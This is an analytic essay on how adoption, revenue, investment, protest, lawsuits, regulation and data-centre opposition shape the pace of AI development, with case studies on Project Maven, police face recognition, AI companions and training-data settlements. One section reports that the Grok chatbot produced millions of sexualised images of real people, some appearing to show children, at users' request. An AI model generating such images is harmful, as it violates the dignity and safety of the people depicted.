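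Narayanan and Kapoor have since put less weight on how fast the models improve. In their September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they say that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They argue that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In this version of the argument, slow adoption delays AI's effects on society but need not delay better models. That makes the thesis harder to refute with benchmark results, but it gives much less support to the idea that the public controls the pace of development.

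They still dispute how much particular demonstrations prove. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the agents' logs. Simple operating systems are common student projects, so the agents could have copied or remembered one. But the critics accept that the demonstration adds to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

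### Where public use limits the pace

How far AI needs the public depends on who can tell whether it has done the work well.

| Work | How a developer learns whether the AI succeeded | How far public adoption limits improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics and short programs | A proof checker or a set of tests | Hardly at all |
| AI research and large software projects | Experiments and the developer's own engineers | Little; ideas and compute probably matter more |
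| Driving | Miles on real roads | Little at first, but more once only rare faults remain |
| Medical diagnosis | Patients' later health | Somewhat; good records and trials matter more than the number of users |
| Selling, negotiating and managing | What customers, rivals and staff do in response | Probably a good deal |

These judgements assume that skill carries over only partly. If it carries over well, the limits in the last three rows will be weaker, although developers will still have to show that their systems are safe. If it carries over badly, large software projects may also depend more on outside users, because an AI company's engineers do not face the same problems as a bank's.

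A developer can sometimes get the experience it needs without waiting for the public to adopt its AI. It can run a test fleet, hire doctors, buy records or, as Reed suggests, go into a business itself. All of these cost money, and some cannot be hurried. A developer that bought an insurance company could use its AI there the next day, but it would still have to wait to see whether customers renewed or left.

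## How does adoption pay for development?

Running test fleets, buying records and hiring doctors all cost money, and training a frontier model costs far more. Developers get this money from customers, or from investors who expect customers later. They spend much of it on compute and some on staff. If this produces a better model, more people may pay to use it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop. Subscribers help fund it whether or not they want AI to advance.

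### What users pay

ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in autumn 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). They made up 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion. Most users pay nothing, but OpenAI began selling advertisements on ChatGPT earlier that year.

AI has also spread at work. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. Firms that already pay for AI are using more of it. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950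 in the previous twelve months. Total spending by customers from a year earlier had increased about ninefold, even after accounting for those who spent less or left.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS give the following results for July to September 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
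| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Company value sought from investors | $1.25 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Origin of the revenue and loss figures | Unnamed people with knowledge of the accounts | The company |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic is legally liable for what it tells buyers of its shares, though companies' quarterly results are usually unaudited. When someone buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, so Anthropic's lead is smaller than it appears in the table.

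News reports often give a run rate instead, recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. But *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The lower figure fits the quarterly results better. Revenue of $10 billion a quarter averages to a run rate of $40 billion, and steady growth of 50% a quarter would bring that rate to about $49 billion by the end of September.

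The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then grew from $30 billion to about $105 billion by August 2026, partly because of coding agents. Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but it is not assured, since OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn.

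### Revenue and capability

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, compared the leading AI developer's revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2026 it reported that revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. As a formula,

new revenue = old revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a 15-point gain takes about thirteen months. The forecasters' median estimate is that revenue is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year, and they do not expect it to keep growing tenfold every thirteen months.

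You and Bye's figures suggest a somewhat weaker relation. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about 16-fold between the start of 2025 and August 2026, while the index should have gained about 22 points, so the run rate rose tenfold for every 18 or 19 points on the index. A leading firm can grow faster than the market by taking customers from a rival, as Anthropic did.

It is also unclear how much of the revenue growth came from better models. Revenue and capability have both risen for several years, and any two things that grow steadily will appear related. The AI Futures Project points out that revenue also depends on how much compute a developer uses to serve customers and its profit from doing so. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many firms have not yet adopted the existing ones.

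Some evidence suggests that customers pay for capability. Appel and colleagues found that businesses' most common uses of Claude tended to cost more than the rare ones, and that price had only a weak effect on use. However, the researchers work for Anthropic, and their data come from 2025. Since then, OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, which suggests that customers do care about price.

### If the public holds back

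Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion and always spends half of it on compute. If its models gain 15 points and the tenfold relation holds, revenue rises to $100 billion and the compute budget to $50 billion. Now suppose public aversion halves the exponent, because some people refuse to use AI and some firms fear their customers' reaction. Revenue then rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and the compute budget reaches $16 billion, less than a third of what it would have been.

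In the original case, the developer would have had that $16 billion budget after gaining 7.5 points, which takes about six months at the recent rate. Halving the exponent would therefore put its budget about six months behind by the end of the thirteen months, and the gap would widen with each further gain.

A smaller budget can also reduce the next gain in capability. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. If that number were 6, ten times the compute would multiply revenue by 10^(6/15), or about 2.5. Each tenfold step in compute would then lead to 0.4 of a tenfold step in revenue, so *g* in the formula for reinforcing loops is 0.4. If an investor gave the developer ten times its current compute, compute would eventually grow by 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1.67 steps, or about 46-fold. With the exponent halved, *g* is 0.2 and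 the total is 1.25 steps, or about 18-fold.

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured how much aversion reduces AI revenue. The example also leaves out investors, who can make up for lost revenue for a time or withdraw funding while sales are still rising.

### Investors pay before customers do

OpenAI's costs in the third quarter were about $21 billion, and customers covered less than half of that. Anthropic's customers covered about 97% of its costs. If a boycott reduced each firm's revenue by a tenth, the loss would equal about 5% of OpenAI's costs and nearly 10% of Anthropic's. But OpenAI could lose far more in investment than in sales if the boycott led investors to expect less growth. A valuation of $1.25 trillion would be about 25 times its annualised revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect a great deal of growth.

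Developers also commit to spending money years in advance. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. That half is roughly $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion on an annualized basis. In the first half of 2026, the company spent 55% of its revenue on compute, down from 201% a year earlier. If it kept spending 55%, it would need average revenue of about $190 billion a year to pay the $105 billion.

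The total may change because some of the agreements are conditional, according to a New York Times tally quoted by The Indian Express, which counted agreements worth up to $807 billion. But Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 under one set of agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is twice what it spent each month on all its compute in the first half of the year.

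Anthropic ordered this capacity before it knew how much customers would use, so a sudden loss of customers in 2027 would leave it with spare chips. It could switch some of them to research, which means a boycott might briefly increase the compute available for new models. This could not last long without new money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would cover about fifteen months of spending at $105 billion a year.

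Adoption can also fail to pay for further development without a boycott. Better models may bring more use but little extra revenue if competition forces prices down. Sales may grow but still disappoint investors, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also own shares in it or will do so after the sale, according to Mint. If such a supplier loses confidence in Anthropic, it may sell the company less on credit and invest less in it at the same time, which could quickly reduce Anthropic's funding.

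### A model of boom and bust

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest collapse after AI disappoints people, as happened in the late 1980s. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how heavy investment could cause another. Each technology in the model has a supply, a demand, a level of investment and a market size, all of which change over time.

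| Quantity | Rate of change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supply, *x* | *bz* − *dx* | Investment creates supply, which decays |
| Demand, *y* | *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy* | Demand grows towards the market size, and supply satisfies some of it |
| Investment, *z* | *αxy* − *cz* | Satisfied demand attracts investment, which fades |
| Market size, *u* | *σ* × (related technologies' demand − own demand), or zero if this is negative | Progress in one technology creates a market for others |

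The letters *b*, *c*, *d*, *r*, *α* and *σ* are constants. The most important are *α*, which the researchers call the investment rate, and *σ*, the rate of diffusion between technologies.

For a single technology with a fixed market of 100, supply and investment can stay constant only when demand equals *cd*/(*bα*), which is 0.1/*α* with the researchers' values. If *α* is 0.002, demand settles at 50. If *α* is below 0.001, the technology would need demand above 100, which the market cannot provide, so supply dies out. If *α* is above about 0.005, the technology never settles. High demand attracts investment, supply keeps arriving after it has satisfied the demand, investment falls, and the cycle starts again.

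The upper threshold is inversely proportional to the size of the market. An investment rate of 0.001 is far too low to cause cycles in a market of 100, but it is about twice the threshold in a market of 1,000. This probably explains the behavior of Roman and Bertolotti's network of ten technologies, each linked to five others. With *α* at 0.001, the network settles down if *σ* is 0.001. If *σ* is 0.005, the technologies enlarge one another's markets and go through irregular booms and busts, most of them larger than the last. Two simulations whose initial demand differs by only 0.01 soon diverge, so even someone who knew all the equations could not predict far ahead when a bust would come.

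The model's booms and busts resemble those in records of 6.1 million trades in non-fungible tokens, digital collectibles that were fashionable in 2021. This resemblance is weak evidence about AI, because many models can produce irregular cycles. Roman and Bertolotti chose their constants to illustrate the possible patterns, not to match real industries, and say the model cannot predict when a downturn will come or how severe it will be.

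Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that supply uses up demand, but Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year before, which suggests that getting some AI made them want more. The second is that investment follows current sales, whereas AI investors pay for capacity that customers may use years later. This second difference could make a real bust worse, because investors can all change their expectations in the same week.

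In the simulations of booms and busts, demand eventually collapses to zero. Under the model's equations, this collapse does not seem permanent, because once supply and investment have faded, nothing prevents demand from growing again, however little is left. The model therefore supports the claim that rapid investment can cause large swings better than the claim that AI might never recover from one.

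### Why use can rise while opinion worsens

People in Switzerland became less willing to let AI make important decisions as ChatGPT became popular. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 1,514 people there in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, both weighted to represent the adult population. The surveys asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, including granting a loan, diagnosing an illness and releasing a prisoner.

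Averaged over the seven decisions, the share who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who said the best way to make these decisions was to involve only humans rose from 18% to 26%. Yet 45% of the people in the second survey had tried ChatGPT, including 15% who used it regularly.

Part of the apparent contradiction comes from the questions. Someone can enjoy using a chatbot to write letters and still object when a bank uses AI to refuse her a loan. The survey also covers only one country and ended in August 2023, before coding agents brought in so much revenue. It can show how opinion and use first diverged, but not what people thought in 2026.

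A person can also benefit from AI and dislike its effect on society. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which each user gains $10 from AI but costs every resident 2 cents, perhaps through fake reviews or lost jobs. If everyone uses it, each person gains $10 and loses $20. They would all be better off if nobody used it, but anyone who stops alone gives up $10 to save 2 cents. Everyone could therefore vote to restrict AI and keep using it until the restrictions passed. The Swiss results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, because the researchers did not ask what people gained from AI or how much they thought it harmed others.

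Some use also comes from employers, who may require staff to use AI even if they dislike it. Sometimes a company's software sends work to the model without involving an employee. Appel and colleagues found that in 77% of business use of Claude through such connections, the model was given whole tasks to complete. Employers' requirements are less likely to explain why so many Swiss people tried ChatGPT within nine months of its release, since most of those who tried it did not use it regularly.

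Public opinion can seem to worsen when new people join a discussion, even if few people have changed their minds. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users in the two months after its release. People in jobs that require programming tended to join early, while those in writing jobs joined later and were less positive. In December 2022, for example, many writers and art directors responded angrily to a man who had used AI tools to make a children's book. The discussion became more critical, which the researchers attribute mainly to these later arrivals rather than to early enthusiasts changing their minds.

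This explains the Swiss results less easily, because Baumann and colleagues weighted both samples by age, gender, language, education and politics. A real change of opinion is more likely there. People with university degrees accepted AI about as much as before, while people with less education became more critical. If graduates are also more likely to choose software for their firms, public opinion could worsen considerably without much effect on sales.

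Dislike also has less effect when people care more about other things. The AI Futures Project predicted that AI would become a much more prominent public concern by 2026. It now calls this its biggest forecasting error, because the survey it follows shows no such increase. It suspects another measure would have shown one.

A developer's budget depends most directly on the people who sign contracts and the people who invest. A manager who doubles a firm's use of Claude adds to Anthropic's revenue even if half the staff resent it. Someone who stops using the free version of ChatGPT costs OpenAI some advertising revenue and perhaps a future subscription, but also saves it the cost of answering their questions. Public dislike of AI can still reduce the budget if it makes a bank afraid to advertise its AI adviser, or makes investors expect laws that would limit sales. Investors could react long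 before a legislature votes on such laws.

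## How have protest and law changed which AI systems are built?

Protest and law can also change AI systems directly. A useful place to start is with the systems that organisations gave up.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for abandoned AI systems in two places. One was the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies with 2,109 entries in October 2025. They found 143 entries that used words such as "suspension" or "withdrawal" to describe how the organisation had responded. They removed 52 of these, mostly because no AI system was involved or because the organisation had only altered the system or later brought it back. Of the remaining 91 systems, 77 were already in use when the organisation abandoned them.

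The researchers also surveyed people who work on AI. From 28 usable responses, they collected 12 examples of abandoned systems, most of which never reached users. They sorted the reasons for abandonment into six categories, and a system could fall into more than one. Ranges below reflect counts that differ between parts of the paper.

| Reason | Example | Database (91 systems) | Survey (12 systems) |
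|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | The system might discriminate | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from staff, users or others affected | Backlash on social media | 45–48 | 5–6 |
| Law and regulation | Data protection rules | 37–38 | 1–2 |
| Development difficulties | The model performs badly | 23–26 | 11–12 |
| Organisational dynamics | Managers change their priorities | 3–10 | 7–8 |
| Limited resources | An existing tool is cheaper | 4 | 6 |

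Developers can seek feedback through consultation, or people can give it unasked through resistance and collective action. In the survey, consultation led to advice not to build in three cases. In two others, users resisted the system or the developers expected academics to resist it. In the database, the feedback was mostly public backlash, criticism from advocacy groups and investigations by journalists. This difference doesn't show that either method works better, because a quiet consultation rarely makes the news and so rarely enters a database of controversies.

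A reason that contributed to a decision may not have been decisive. Critics complained that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, produced misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. The database also includes cases where nothing was abandoned, which lists of abandoned technologies usually leave out. Only about 4% of its entries ended in abandonment, but this is not a success rate for protest, since many entries describe incidents in which nobody demanded a withdrawal.

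Companies sometimes bring back AI systems they abandoned, or withdraw them only in part. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but carried on in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product but kept the rest.

### Google and the Pentagon

In September 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. On 7 June the head of Google's cloud business announced in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) that the company would honour the contract but seek no further work on Maven.

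Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) notes that the company would still help the military with cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The protest changed Google's decision but did not stop Maven. Palantir now supplies Maven Smart Systems, which helps soldiers identify possible targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has made it a core military system with several years of funding.

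Google's pledge lasted almost seven years, until the company removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" in February 2025. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) identified the removal by comparing screenshots. Google announced the new principles in a post, *Responsible AI*, which cites a global competition for leadership in AI and does not mention weapons. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

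In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about a thousand, but Google kept the deal. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed current and former staff about why the protest had failed. They said layoffs had made workers easier to replace and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists people once used to organise. The company could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the US government named eight companies in its agreements of 1 May.

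Some of the objectors had skills that are hard to replace. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a first-hand account, describes a 25-page proposal that included contract language. Research scientist Alex Turner resigned in June, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Their resignations had not ended the deal by late October. This is some evidence against Drago's view that scarce researchers have considerable influence, though a few resignations reveal little about the effect a hundred would have.

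The two protests also differed in how much they could affect what Google built. The Maven contract was for work on a particular use, so refusing it meant that Google's engineers would not do that work. Gemini is a general-purpose model that Google would build anyway. A successful protest in 2026 could have changed who used the model and on what terms, but it probably would have changed little about the model itself. It might have affected the safety filters, which Google must adjust at the government's request, according to a legal researcher Nolan interviewed.

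Customers may have had more effect on OpenAI. After it signed its own Pentagon deal, some people boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

### Police face recognition

Critics of face recognition have limited its sale and also made it more accurate. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test about a year later, all three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage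 points. Amazon's program, which the first study had not included, misclassified 31% of them. This comparison is good evidence that publicity caused at least some of the improvement.

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three companies announced limits on face recognition within four days. IBM said it no longer sold general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using its face recognition software for a year, then extended the ban indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law regulated it, and Congress has not passed such a law.

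American police continued to use face recognition from other suppliers. Clearview AI, which compares a suspect's face with billions of pictures taken from the internet, said in 2023 that police had run nearly a million searches with its software. That figure comes from the company, which benefits from appearing popular, but police contracts confirm that forces kept buying face recognition.

Some legal restrictions were also temporary. Virginia stopped most local police from using face recognition in July 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, a year later. New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022. The British government announced in January 2026 that it would increase the number of police vans with live face recognition from 10 to 50.

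Lawsuits have achieved narrower but useful changes. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a face recognition program matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. Under a 2024 settlement, the city's police may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition result alone. The European Union went further by banning police from using live face recognition in public places from February 2025, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

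### AI companions

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case proceed. That October, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

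The lawsuit is one of several possible reasons for the new age limit. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies, and two senators proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced the limit. It is hard to say which was decisive, because all of them pressed the company to restrict minors' access. The decision was substantial because the company gave up the main use of its product by an entire group of customers. But teenagers can still use a different chatbot or lie about their age.

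Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine if the operator knows they are minors. Families have also sued other companies. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and contributed to deaths.

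China's government regulated without waiting for court cases. In December 2025 it issued draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over a conversation if a user talked about suicide. Rules on such services took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the human-like agents that users could customise.

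Two competitors made the same change just before a legal deadline, which is strong evidence that the law caused it. The Chinese withdrawals also affected adults, while Character.AI's limit applied only to minors. Adults attached to the withdrawn agents had less chance of getting them back than GPT-4o's supporters did, because the companies could not restore them without satisfying the regulator.

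### Sexual images

Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's pictures that the chatbot had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Less than a week later, it said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters journalists found in early February that Grok still sometimes produced such images, so X's announcement is stronger evidence that its policy changed than that the product was fixed. Indonesia and Malaysia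 lifted their blocks within about three weeks.

The episode probably also changed European law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act that contained no ban on these systems. After the scandal, legislators added a ban that applies from 2 December 2026 and covers AI-generated intimate images made without consent and images of child sexual abuse. This is one of the clearer cases of cause and effect, because the earlier proposal shows what the Commission had planned before the public reacted.

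The same amendments tightened the rules on one specific abuse but loosened the EU AI Act's general rules. According to The National Law Review, they postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 includes measures against AI models that generate child abuse images.

These bans will probably affect large companies the most, because governments can reach their offices and bank accounts. Anyone with a suitable computer can still download an image model and remove its safeguards, and some people will. But many of Grok's users only had to type a request under a stranger's photograph, and they may not go to that much trouble.

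### Training data

Illustrators and writers have had to contest the use of work that developers had already copied. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 85% of visual artists refused to use generative AI. A boycott cannot undo the copying, so illustrators and writers have relied mainly on technical barriers and lawsuits.

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of training text. In about a year, sites had used these files to close off 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and neither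 method affects copies developers have already made.

Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion without having to destroy any of its models. In June 2025, before the settlement, an American judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books and to destroy the pirated files. The ruling left developers free to buy printed books and scan them, which Anthropic had already done with millions of volumes.

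A penalty that would ruin a small developer can quickly become affordable for a large one. Anthropic's settlement payment equalled more than three months of its revenue at the time, but would equal about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Music companies have won larger changes to products. When the song generator Udio settled with Universal Music in October 2025, it stopped letting users download the songs they made and began work on a licensed service. Some news publishers have sold licences to OpenAI and Amazon, while others continue to sue. Courts have not yet settled how far fair use protects AI training in general, so in a few years today's licences may look unnecessary or cheap.

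### Which changes lasted?

| Case | Changed decision | Position in late 2026 | Where the activity went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Google left and renounced weapons work | Reversed | Palantir, then back to Google in a broader form |
| Police face recognition | Three large firms stopped selling to American police | Police use continues | Specialist suppliers |
| Companions in the US | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors | More laws and lawsuits | Possibly other chatbots |
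| Companions in China | Two large firms disabled custom agents | Rules in force | Unclear |
| Sexual images | X restricted Grok; the EU and Britain passed laws | EU ban applies from December | Probably smaller apps and private computers |
| Training data | Developers paid settlements and bought licences | Many lawsuits unresolved | Partly to purchased and licensed works |

By the strict standard, protest or law changed which systems were built only if the work neither moved elsewhere nor resumed. Project Maven clearly fails that standard, and police face recognition mostly fails it, although its accuracy did improve. The other cases are too recent to judge confidently.

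Laws have not always lasted longer than company promises. Virginia's face recognition ban lasted only one year, while Google's pledge lasted almost seven, even though Google could delete it without asking anyone. In both cases, the buyer was a government agency with a strong interest in the technology, and other companies were willing to supply it. Few politicians want to defend chatbots that talk to children about sex or programs that undress strangers in photos, so the rules on companion chatbots and sexual images will probably last longer.

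These reactions changed who could use a system, what it would produce or which data went into it, but none visibly delayed a frontier model. Restrictions on training data could become an exception if they eventually leave developers short of good text, but the settlements so far have mainly raised the price of the data.

### Does fear of AI help the companies?

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that much public opposition to AI helps the companies it targets. They call this opposition a moral panic, a term sociologists use for outrage that far exceeds the actual harm. In the usual account of a moral panic, newspapers exaggerate an incident, public figures condemn an unpopular group, and the controls introduced in response outlast the panic. They argue that AI differs because the leaders of AI companies spread the alarm themselves.

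Critics suggest that AI companies benefit from warnings of catastrophe in several ways. A warning that a product could destroy civilisation also implies to investors that it is extremely powerful. Talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from pollution, working conditions and the use of other people's writing. Fear can lead to licensing rules that only large firms can afford. And when people speak of "AI" as one independent actor, they forget that particular managers made the decisions.

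Liguori similarly argues that the focus on "rogue" models lets company leaders escape blame for what they are choosing to do now, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over current military contracts, not speculation about an AI apocalypse. But Turner, who resigned over the same Pentagon deal, had worked on AI safety, so at least for him, concern about what future systems might do did not replace concern about present ones.

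The laws on AI companions and sexual images are also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the distraction argument, because legislators passed them while warnings of human extinction were common in the news. Legislators might have done more without those warnings, but nobody has identified a bill on existing harms that failed because its supporters had turned to hypothetical ones.

AI companies can also lose money by acting on their own warnings. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government responded by telling the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, a decision the company challenged in court. OpenAI interrupted some of its own training after security incidents in 2026, which it would not have needed to do just for advertising. These examples show that the companies' warnings are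 not simply a sales technique, though they don't prove that the warnings are sincere or that the companies never profit from them.

The training data case better fits the argument about large firms. Expensive settlements and licences favour developers that can pay, even though the people who sued wanted to protect authors. But the lawsuits were over specific copied works, so this advantage did not come from vague fear.

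All five cases began with an identifiable use or harm, so they are limited evidence about diffuse fear. But they support the paper's advice to name the system and the people responsible for it. Garcia sued one company over one product, and the EU's new ban defines what a system may not produce. Google's critics in 2026 were equally specific and still lost, so precision helps only if someone can also make the company respond.

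Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content, and OpenAI and Anthropic have started adding watermarks to comply. The Act is a general law, so this example, which appears in Luccioni and LaCroix's own paper, contradicts their claim that laws aimed at "AI" as a whole must fail because the word covers so many different things. The watermarks are still of little benefit because both companies let only approved organisations use the tools that detect them, so a teacher who wants to check an essay cannot use those tools yet.

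## How much has opposition to data centres slowed AI?

The lawsuits and bans on particular uses of AI did not visibly delay a frontier model. Opposition to data centres is more likely to, because developers cannot train models or serve customers without them. By the end of 2026, Americans had blocked or delayed projects that were together announced at hundreds of billions of dollars, but most of the capacity due in 2027 was still going ahead.

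### Why opponents target buildings

Residents have more say over data centres than over updates to ChatGPT, because a data centre needs suitably zoned land, a grid connection and often water for cooling, and local or state officials control much of this. El Cronista reports that Verity Harding, DeepMind's former global policy director, wondered at a November conference whether people object to the buildings themselves or whether data centres are just the tangible part of AI that they can vote against.

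Opponents of data centres most often mention electricity prices, noise and environmental damage, according to Mint, but some also oppose AI itself because they expect it to destroy jobs. Gallup found in May 2026 that 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their local area. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* cites an August survey by Heatmap that put opposition at 75%. In Ohio it was 55%, according to a university poll reported in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*. These polls asked about local sites, so some respondents who were opposed might accept a data centre elsewhere.

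Residents' power to block a project also has limits. In Saline, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents had voted against it, according to Fortune. Officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a temporary ban on data centres after a state senator told them they had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records a judge's ruling that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not force a vote on a data centre's tax incentives.

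### From local refusals to statewide pauses

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It counted at least 48 projects worth $156 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025, though its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* also gives the total as $152 billion. Its *Q1 2026* adds at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period, according to Fortune. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) gives a lower total of $68 billion for the second quarter.

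*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that local governments had adopted more than 300 bans and moratoriums on data centres since 2023, most of them in 2026. State legislatures were slower. MultiState notes that members proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states in early 2026, and that Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

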